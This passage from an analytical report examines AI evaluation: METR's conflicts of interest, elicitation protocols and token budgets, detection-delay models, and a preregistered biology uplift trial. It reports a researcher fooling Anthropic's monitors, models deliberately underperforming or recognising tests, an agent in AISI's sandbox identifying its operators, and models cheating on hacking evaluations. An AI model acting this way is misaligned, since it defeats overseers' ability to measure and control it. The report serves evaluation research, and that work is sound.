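If the $10 million was part of the $71 million in recent commitments, it would be about 14% of the total. The funding chain also doesn't show which result the donors would prefer. They gain when Anthropic looks safe because they have invested in it, but they also fund work on AI risk and may be more impressed by evidence of danger. Gyges needs further evidence to show that these connections make METR lenient.

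Gyges puts the least weight on Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement, but METR will find this objection the hardest to answer. Even if METR moved offices, excluded staff with close ties and refused tokens, Anthropic could still withdraw its access. METR's staff can take that risk into account even if Anthropic never makes or intends a threat.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, including METR, that published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. Bak-Coleman traced the members' funders and staff and found many overlaps. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities help to set up evaluators, and employees move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously worked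 for OpenAI, for a charity that funds AI safety work and for a research centre supported by similar donors.

These moves create an incentive even when nobody has acted improperly. An evaluator who might want a job at an AI company has a reason not to offend it, and one who used to work there may trust former colleagues too readily. But former employees also know where problems are likely to be. We can't tell which effect is larger by counting moves between organisations. Bak-Coleman made the diagrams of these connections with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes, so the individual links need checking.

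Bak-Coleman's main argument is about public trust in evaluators, and it doesn't depend on finding a biased result. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, staff are meant to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman invites readers to apply this test to a hypothetical oil industry in which investors in BP and Shell fund a charity that funds the inspectors. Most people would trust those inspectors less. Their findings wouldn't necessarily be wrong, but evaluators are of little use to a public that doesn't believe them.

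### The opposite suspicion

Curi reports that other critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism and their closeness to the companies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a possible threat to human survival. The complaint about these ties suggests that METR would exaggerate danger, while the complaint about closeness to the companies suggests that it would play danger down. The same person could feel both pressures, but they may not cancel out, since an evaluator might be alarmed about AI in general and still be lenient towards a company run by friends.

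METR investigated an AI agent incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended, but that doesn't establish when any talks about the seat began.

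METR's record gives little support to the charge of alarmism. It judged the risk to be low in its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, and concluded in its four-company study that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust. It also corrected its first estimate for GPT-5.4 for reward hacking, when it could have led with the more alarming uncorrected figure.

The same reviews are more consistent with the charge of leniency, because METR repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments but accepted its conclusion that the risk was low. Such a review doesn't oblige the company to delay anything. But METR may have been right each time. As models become more capable, it will be easier to tell whether METR is willing to reject a company's conclusion as well as its reasoning.

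### METR's defence

METR's best defence is that it has published findings that must have been unwelcome to the companies. In March 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR told donors that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. It added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so the same attack would be very hard for current models. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published findings of similar weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

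METR's disclosures help too. Gyges and Bak-Coleman both quote METR's own documents, and without METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report, outsiders wouldn't know that the report left out unflattering claims. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they still don't know by how much.

Alternative evaluators are also scarce. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. A rule that excluded everyone with friends, former colleagues or past funding in common might exclude most of the people who could do the work. This is a good reason to keep using METR for now, but a weaker reason to rely on METR alone or to stop training people from outside this circle.

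Formal access may not be enough if company employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to AP, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

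The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company may have good reasons to control how employees share secrets, even with an approved evaluator. But the three researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, an evaluator might receive every document it requests but not learn about others it should request. The missing information would probably be more bad news than good, because employees take little risk by passing on good news. METR published its criticism of OpenAI's monitoring less than two weeks later, so the dispute hadn't stopped it from publishing unfavourable findings about the company.

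### Telling softness from accuracy

The most direct test would compare METR's private reports with its public ones. Someone could take every finding in the private reports, ask reviewers who don't know which findings METR published to rate how well the evidence supports each one, and then calculate:

publication gap = share of reassuring findings published − share of worrying findings published

Suppose METR's private reports contain 20 reassuring and 20 worrying findings, all equally well supported and important. If METR publishes 16 of the reassuring findings and 10 of the worrying ones, the publication rates are 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The public report would then be more reassuring than the full set of findings justifies.

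The next step would be to find out who removed the missing findings. If METR dropped two from each group and the companies redacted the rest, METR's own cuts would look even-handed. But METR might have accepted redactions it could have contested, so the comparison should include its objections to them. The reviewers would need access to confidential material and could not depend on the companies' goodwill for their next project.

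METR has made a similar comparison between the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report, as Brinsa describes. METR (2026) also published both the original and updated versions of its own review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can use these to check whether METR's criticism softened after Anthropic promised changes, although they can't see anything METR removed before the first version.

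Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, believes that careful readers of its report can interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can. METR published its methods in an appendix, though not its prompts or code. With this much evidence, outside scientists can notice when an evaluator has been too friendly. The heavily redacted study of research speed gives them much less evidence.

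Later events can also help if METR makes predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the months after March 2026, but "substantially" could cover many outcomes. A stated probability that agents would pass a particular test by a particular date would be easier to score. Over many such predictions, METR would seem too lenient if dangers it considered unlikely kept appearing, and too alarmist if the dangers it expected mostly did not appear, unless the companies had prevented them by acting on its warnings.

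METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company study in late 2026. If it publishes how many companies start and how many finish, readers can at least calculate how much a departure could have changed the result.

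## The UK institute's experiments on how much ability testers miss

METR depends on access that a company can withdraw. A company that tests its own model can get a low score without anyone's cooperation, by giving the model a plain prompt, few tools and one short attempt. This costs less than a thorough test and requires no false statement. It also leaves much the same record, a list of failures, as a thorough test of a weak model would. An undeservedly high score takes more work, because the tester has to run extra tests and publish the best result, or overlook cheating that may show up in the transcripts.

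An elicitation baseline is the score a model gets with a simple, fully described set-up that anyone can repeat. Testers then report how much each improvement to the set-up adds to that score. If a company's published score is no higher than the baseline, the company probably hasn't tried very hard to draw out the model's abilities. Testers can't tell from the baseline how much ability is still hidden, but if the latest improvement added a lot, the next one may too.

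### The protocol for elicitation experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) standardised these experiments across its teams in 2025. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives many of the numbers that the checklist leaves out.

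Researchers start with a baseline. They also decide which kind of analysis to run, and try the experiment on a small scale to find faults in it.

The testers then vary the set-up. They may write prompts that break the task into parts, or give the model a command line or internet access. They may generate several answers and pick the best, have copies of the model criticise each other, or build a scaffold, a program that guides the model through repeated rounds of work. They also look for and fix gross failures, such as misuse of a tool. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have. The right amount of effort depends on which attackers the testers are imitating, since attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

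The researchers must tune the set-up on different tasks from those they use for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final test. Nobody should look at the final test tasks until the tuning is finished.

In the final test, the model attempts each task several times. To help choose the number of tasks, the researchers use a power analysis, which calculates how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. They report the score with a standard error or an interval.

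Finally, the testers record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why. This record is the best evidence of effort because it shows whether they gave up after two prompts or fifty. AISI's researchers report failed experiments as well as successful ones, but mainly to help colleagues avoid repeating work. Outsiders can judge the effort only if the institute publishes the record.

### How tuning on the test raises the score

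Suppose a test has 20 tasks, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each one whatever prompt it gets. A tester who tries ten prompts on all 20 tasks and reports the best score will report about 67% on average, although no prompt is better than any other. If the tester then runs the top-scoring prompt on 20 new tasks, the average score falls back to 50%.

The extra 17 points come from the same selection effect as publishing the best of five tests, but here the tester may not notice it, because trying prompts until one works looks like careful testing. The practice is sound as long as the final score comes from tasks that weren't used to choose the prompt.

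Scoring a model on held-out tasks removes the upward error from overfitting but makes the score noisier. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and the tester reserves 25 of them, a score of 50% on those 25 has a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 5 points for all 100. Held-out tasks also don't show whether the tester made too little effort. Someone who tries a single prompt can't overfit to the test but will probably underestimate the model.

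### Larger budgets

The simplest way to limit a model's performance is to stop it early. Most tests cap the number of tokens a model may read and write during an attempt.

In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular published results from tests that gave models much larger token budgets on the two organisations' private hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the limit was 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the institute's tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. The institute cautioned that it had run enough attempts to show the trend but not to estimate the success rates precisely.

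Tests of long cyber attacks gave a similar result. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off. This gain required no special skill from the person running the model.

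Results in other subjects are less consistent. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far larger inference budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside hacking.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
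| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems.

The small gains in software depend on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of the range of budgets used in published tests, by which point most of that improvement had already happened. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the summary will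 think that ordinary software tests miss a great deal, which is true only of tests with small budgets.

In hacking tests, the token budget can change the conclusion. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. No model completed the institute's 20-hour simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

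AISI had used the 2.5-million-token limit because, without it, the models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon on its tasks. The limit also made models easier to compare. AISI disclosed that the figures understated what the models could do. But a low limit also distorts comparisons over time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

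### Repeated attempts and better tools

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer. The gains in success over the first submission ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench gained 14 points, even though a larger token budget had barely helped there, so a score that stops rising with one kind of effort may still rise with another.

In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. This helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Hackers often get such feedback, because an attack either works or fails. Someone who asks a model for medical advice usually doesn't, so a test with perfect feedback can overstate how useful the model would be to them.

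The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

The institute also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate rose from 42% with one long attempt to 61% when success in any of the ten short attempts counted. On FrontierMath it barely changed, and some of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. So the best set-up for one model may lower another's score.

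Tools can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated attacks when the software around it used compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the model can keep track of it. A tester who leaves out compaction may wrongly conclude that the model can't plan a long attack, when it only lacks a record of its earlier work.

### A model that fails at one budget and passes at another

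AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If a developer's capability threshold were 20%, the model would be below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

Between the two budgets, the number of tokens doubles about 4.6 times and success rises by 25 points, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the gains are steady, as they roughly were in the institute's experiments, then:

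success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million tokens)

The model reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. An attacker could easily afford this, since the institute's attempts cost about $10 on average even with a limit of 50 million tokens.

A reader who knows only that the model scored 5% can't make this correction. Knowing the budget would help a little, because the reader could see that it was small, but estimating the slope requires a second score at a larger budget. The report also has to state whether the score was still rising at the highest budget, because a curve that has flattened, as on HealthBench, shouldn't be extended. It should give the number of attempts, the tools, any feedback the model received, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

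Price also matters. Suppose an attempt costs $1 at the small budget and $10 at the large one. Dividing by the success rates gives an average cost per success of $20 at the small budget and $33 at the large one. The small budget would then be the cheaper way to use the model, even though it makes the model look harmless. This holds only if failures are partly bad luck. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, repeating the failed attempts wastes money.

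### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI asks outside evaluators for most of this information in guidance published in May 2026. It also asks them to state what kind of claim they are making. Under the guidance, evaluators estimating what a model can do should use the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably have. Those comparing models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and those testing safeguards should imitate the strongest attack the relevant adversary could plausibly make. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators should call it a lower bound.

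OpenAI says it now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to work with the model that way. This should prevent the most obvious underestimates of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a common set-up for comparing different companies' coding agents, which may favour OpenAI if its models work better with its own software. Evaluators could check this by repeating the comparison with a rival's software.

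### What company reports left out

OpenAI was responding to a real weakness in published evaluations, including its own. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, based the criticism described earlier on company reports from around spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the model was still below its threshold, but did not explain how the scores supported that conclusion or what score would have changed it. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance.

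Stein-Perlman also compared company scores with outsiders' scores. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. There may be a good reason for that, but a newer model scoring less than half as high as an older one needs an explanation.

In Stein-Perlman's most striking example, other researchers repeated one of Meta's hacking tests and raised the score from 5% to 100%. The figures match the GPT-4 Turbo case described earlier, in which most of the increase came from better tools and a better procedure, and the rest from repeated attempts. The example is therefore sound, but it combines the effects of two changes. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but objects that Meta's test couldn't have shown this.

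Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples therefore show that serious under-elicitation happened, but not how often.

Some practices have improved. Google DeepMind rescored its one test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, which raised the result from about 0.15 to 0.72. By March 2026, AISI found that some organisations were reporting their budget limits, though not consistently. OpenAI's guidance is more detailed than anything Stein-Perlman had available, but it is written for outside evaluators and mostly covers how to run and describe a test. It doesn't recommend that developers state in advance which score would change their minds.

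### How a growing gap delays detection

If testers miss more in each new generation of models, they may also notice a dangerous one too late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and give each part of the scale a detection rate, which reflects how well tests catch abilities that an AI really has. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests never produce false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

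If the detection rate has a constant value k, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the truth on average. The chance that tests never notice models crossing a threshold is:

chance of a miss = e^−(k × length of the scale above the threshold)

If the rate changes along the scale, one multiplies the rate in each stretch by the stretch's length and adds the results. With a threshold at 5, a constant rate of 0.5 gives a miss probability of e^−2.5, or about 8%. If the rate instead drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, the sum falls from 2.5 to (0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%.

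Bova and colleagues compare this case with testing that is four times as sensitive up to level 6. They measure the delay in steps of AI progress, each of which raises the danger by one level.

| Situation | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant detection rate: average delay | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Constant detection rate: chance of a miss | Almost 0 | Just under 10% |
| Rate drops above level 6: average delay | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |
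| Rate drops above level 6: chance of a miss | About 10% | About 40% |

The average delay with weak testing is shorter after the rate drops only because it excludes crossings that the tests never detect. Strong testing performs fairly well here because it has a full level above the threshold in which to detect the crossing. If the threshold is beyond the range of good tests, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% for both weak and strong testing.

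These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates for real tests, and real abilities don't lie on a single scale. But AISI's results suggest one way the detection rate could fall at the top of the scale. A fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks, the ones that distinguish the newest models.

Bova and colleagues also list motivated reasoning as a cause of failure. A developer with a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then design new tests to justify the dismissal. The developer would then treat the model as safer than it is, even though the original test worked.

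### When a failed test limits the risk

A model that testers couldn't get to do something dangerous might still do it for someone else, though testers would like to rule that out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two possible reasons. A user might be better than the testers at drawing out the ability, or the model might perform better in use than it did in the test.

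The first problem depends on how the testers compare with likely attackers, as described earlier. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but not everyone who might improve an open-weight model over the following years. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the result gets worse.

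Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, add that testers can have advantages that users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. They want regulators to make developers explain why their elicitation was good enough and have outside experts review the explanation. They argue that a developer that can't justify its elicitation shouldn't continue development. They see no way yet to justify elicitation for harm that a model might cause on its own.

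Such harm is hard to rule out partly because a model might deliberately underperform on tests. According to Redwood Research, the developer can argue that this is unlikely, for example because the model can't work out how to do it or its scores follow the usual pattern across easy and hard tasks. Otherwise, the developer can train the model on similar tasks and show that this removes any underperformance.

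Training may not correct deliberate underperformance if the model does it on only a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the rest. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so training never penalised the underperformance. Training also works poorly if graders can't tell a good attempt from a deliberately mediocre one.

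### Models with a known hidden ability

In ordinary tests, nobody knows the true score, so nobody can measure directly how much the testers missed. Redwood Research describes a way round this, which Greenblatt and colleagues developed using "password-locked" models. The researchers train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The testers try to recover the ability without the password, and the researchers compare the results:

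share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10 when locked and 70 with the password, testers who raise its locked score to 55 have recovered 75% of the hidden ability and left an elicitation gap of 15 points. An organisation could give the same locked models to a company, an institute and an outside evaluator. If one group recovered much less than the others, readers would have reason to distrust its low scores elsewhere. AISI used a related exercise in 2025 to evaluate ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance.

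Success in such an exercise doesn't guarantee success with a real model. Researchers built the locked models to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might hide its ability differently. Redwood Research still thinks that success with several varied examples would be fairly strong evidence. A harder problem is that researchers can hide only an ability they already know how to bring out, so the exercise can't show whether testers would find an ability that nobody has seen.

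### Models that recognise a test

A model has to recognise when it is being tested to underperform selectively. Redwood Research wrote that models at the time were probably not capable of targeted underperformance, but evaluators can no longer assume that models won't notice a test. In the GPT-5.5 test described earlier, the model often recognised the evaluation, though it still answered correctly. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found no signs of such recognition in the comparison runs.

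Test environments can reveal a lot about who runs them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent confined to an isolated part of its research platform had identified the institute by name. The agent had also identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite the institute's initial precautions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any time a model says it recognises a test, and to discuss how that recognition might affect the result. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure this.

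Cheating is easier to find than holding back, because the transcript often shows how the model got its answer. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Evaluators are right to remove successes that came from cheating, but they can't add back the tasks on which a model silently held back. If models do hold back, the corrected score will be too low, even if the evaluator doesn't want a low one.

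## A preregistered trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

A full record of the settings tried shows how much effort testers made, but they can still choose which results to stress after seeing them. Preregistration removes much of that choice because testers publish their plan before they have results.

If an AI model gives people no help at all, and testers compare people with and without it on five unrelated tasks, each comparison has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Testers who name one main task in advance keep the risk at 5%. Testers who compare enough subgroups of participants will also eventually find one that the model seems to help. A tester who checks the data five times during the trial, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. If no main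 task was named in advance, testers who hope for a reassuring result can report the task on which the model helped least.

A preregistered trial can still be badly designed. If the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI, the two groups will get similar results however useful the model is. An evaluator who wanted to show that AI gives little help could preregister such a trial and follow the plan exactly.

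### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Most of the researchers were at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five basic laboratory tasks. Three core tasks used harmless materials to simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions.

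An independent statistician assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assignment used random numbers from a public source, taken at times registered beforehand, so nobody could repeat the draw to get groups they preferred. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Two couriers with no part in the design or analysis collected the samples under code names, and the judges received both groups' samples mixed together.

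The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it and five in the internet group.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core task: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Other task: measuring out liquids | 82% | 78% |
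| Other task: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, though the one for growing cells came close. On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

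Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of any benefit is about 85%. (The two intervals end at the same figure by coincidence.) The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons partly count the same people again.

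### What the team registered, and when

| Time of the decision | What the team decided |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | The main outcome, a one-sided test of whether AI helps, and the method of random assignment |
| After the start, but before the analysts knew who was in which group | A statistical test better suited to small numbers, most of the subgroup comparisons, and a lower success level for the virus task |
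| Afterwards | The combined estimate of 1.4, and comparisons by how heavily people used the models or YouTube |

After the trial, the team cut the level required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach the original. A suspicious reader would examine this change most closely. When the team made it, they could have known how many people had succeeded overall, but not which group those people belonged to. The change could therefore raise the number of successes, but the team could not have chosen it to favor one group.

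The combined estimate needs more caution. Hong and colleagues label it post hoc, and they chose among several models by how well each predicted held-out data, which is a reasonable rule. But they decided to combine the tasks only after the registered comparison turned out weak. Active Site's plain-language summary puts the registered result of 5% against 7% beside a "best estimate" of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the later model, but a reader could easily mistake it for the interval around the registered result, which is much wider.

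### Why nine successes settle so little

If AI had exactly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about 10 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished. With five successes in the internet group, the difference would have been significant under the registered test only if at least 13 people in the AI group had finished. The team would therefore have had to report a doubling as "no significant difference."

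The AI group had fewer successes than the internet group, which makes it less likely that AI doubles the success rate but doesn't rule it out. If the true rates were 5% without AI and 10% with it, the AI group would do no better than the internet group in about one trial in seven, and worse in about one in twelve. As Active Site says, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The test was weaker than the team had planned because the tasks proved much harder than pilot work and expert advice had suggested. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

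A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The alternative is a main outcome that more people achieve. But the team had a good reason to require all three core tasks, since someone who fails any of them has not made a virus.

### Two ways to quote the trial

The trial's results could be reported selectively without misstating any figure. A company that wanted to play down the risk could write that novices with the best models and no filters did slightly worse than novices with a search engine. A campaigner could write that AI users did better at 21 of 22 steps, and that among people who attended regularly, 80% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells compared with 62% of the internet group, a significant difference.

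Readers can check both claims against the registration. The campaigner's figure for growing cells comes from a supporting analysis of a secondary outcome, and the team did not correct for the number of outcomes it tested. Among all 153 participants, the same comparison narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues write that AI "did improve" performance at growing cells, a stronger claim than their main analysis of that task supports.

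The registered main outcome supports the company's position, but the trial was designed to detect more than a doubling, so it can't rule out a moderate increase. The plan also set no level of uplift below which AI help would count as harmless.

The trial also bears on a wider dispute over tacit knowledge, the practical know-how learned at the bench rather than from a text. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on lab inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells without any AI, which gives this argument some support. The main outcome counts against it, because more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to combine the three skills.

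### A study that found a large effect

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The study used eight sets of computer-based biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Active Site used some of the same models.

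The 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. That is still a large effect, and even the low end of the interval is above the laboratory trial's combined estimate of about 1.4. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets and slightly worse on the eighth, a long virology exercise. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, which they suggest left the models less to add.

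The two studies measure different things:

- Active Site recorded whether a person produced a physical sample that met a fixed standard. Each participant gave a single yes or no on the main outcome.
- Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a person submitted a correct answer. Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered many questions each, and another 47 typically did one programming task.

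A participant can copy a model's correct answer into a form, but can't copy the manual skill that lab work requires. The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so some participants would have done better by accepting the model's answers. Repeated questions also give a study far more data per person, which is one reason a study of 57 people could find a clear effect when a trial of 153 could not.

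*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. But it also describes two older studies, in which OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and RAND ran an exercise in planning attacks. Neither found a significant benefit, even though both were paper exercises rather than laboratory work. So the age of the models probably matters as well as the kind of task.

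The wording of the problem may matter too. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write benchmark questions in the right technical terms. Novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, and often couldn't tell when the answer was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues had more freedom in their methods than Active Site did. They describe no preregistration, so readers can't compare what they did with an earlier plan. They stopped collecting data on one set of questions early and collected more on other sets instead. Their reason was sound, since some participants had found the questions posted online. The researchers who gathered the data also didn't see any results until the end, which guards against stopping at a convenient moment. Zhang and colleagues randomised only the programming tasks and switched the ten non-scientists between AI and no AI by a fixed rotation, although *From Protocol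 to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls both studies randomised trials. An effect this large probably doesn't depend on these choices, though its exact size might.

### Who ran and paid for the studies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, funded the laboratory trial together with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum's members would gain from a finding that their models are harmless, while a biosecurity funder has more reason to want evidence of danger. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's ten-person advisory board, and staff from six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, helped with the design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, but the advisory board authorised publication.

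Unlike blinding, preregistration helps with this last point, because outsiders can ask what became of a trial that was on a public register from the start. Hong and colleagues also published their analysis plan and code, so anyone can check whether they followed the plan.

Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran the computer-based study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Their paper names no outside funder. SecureBio's work is easier to justify if AI makes biology more dangerous, while Scale AI has customers who might prefer a finding that it does not. The two studies are also connected, since one of Zhang's co-authors at SecureBio sat on the laboratory trial's adjudication committee and Scale AI helped with the trial's operations.

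### What the transcripts revealed

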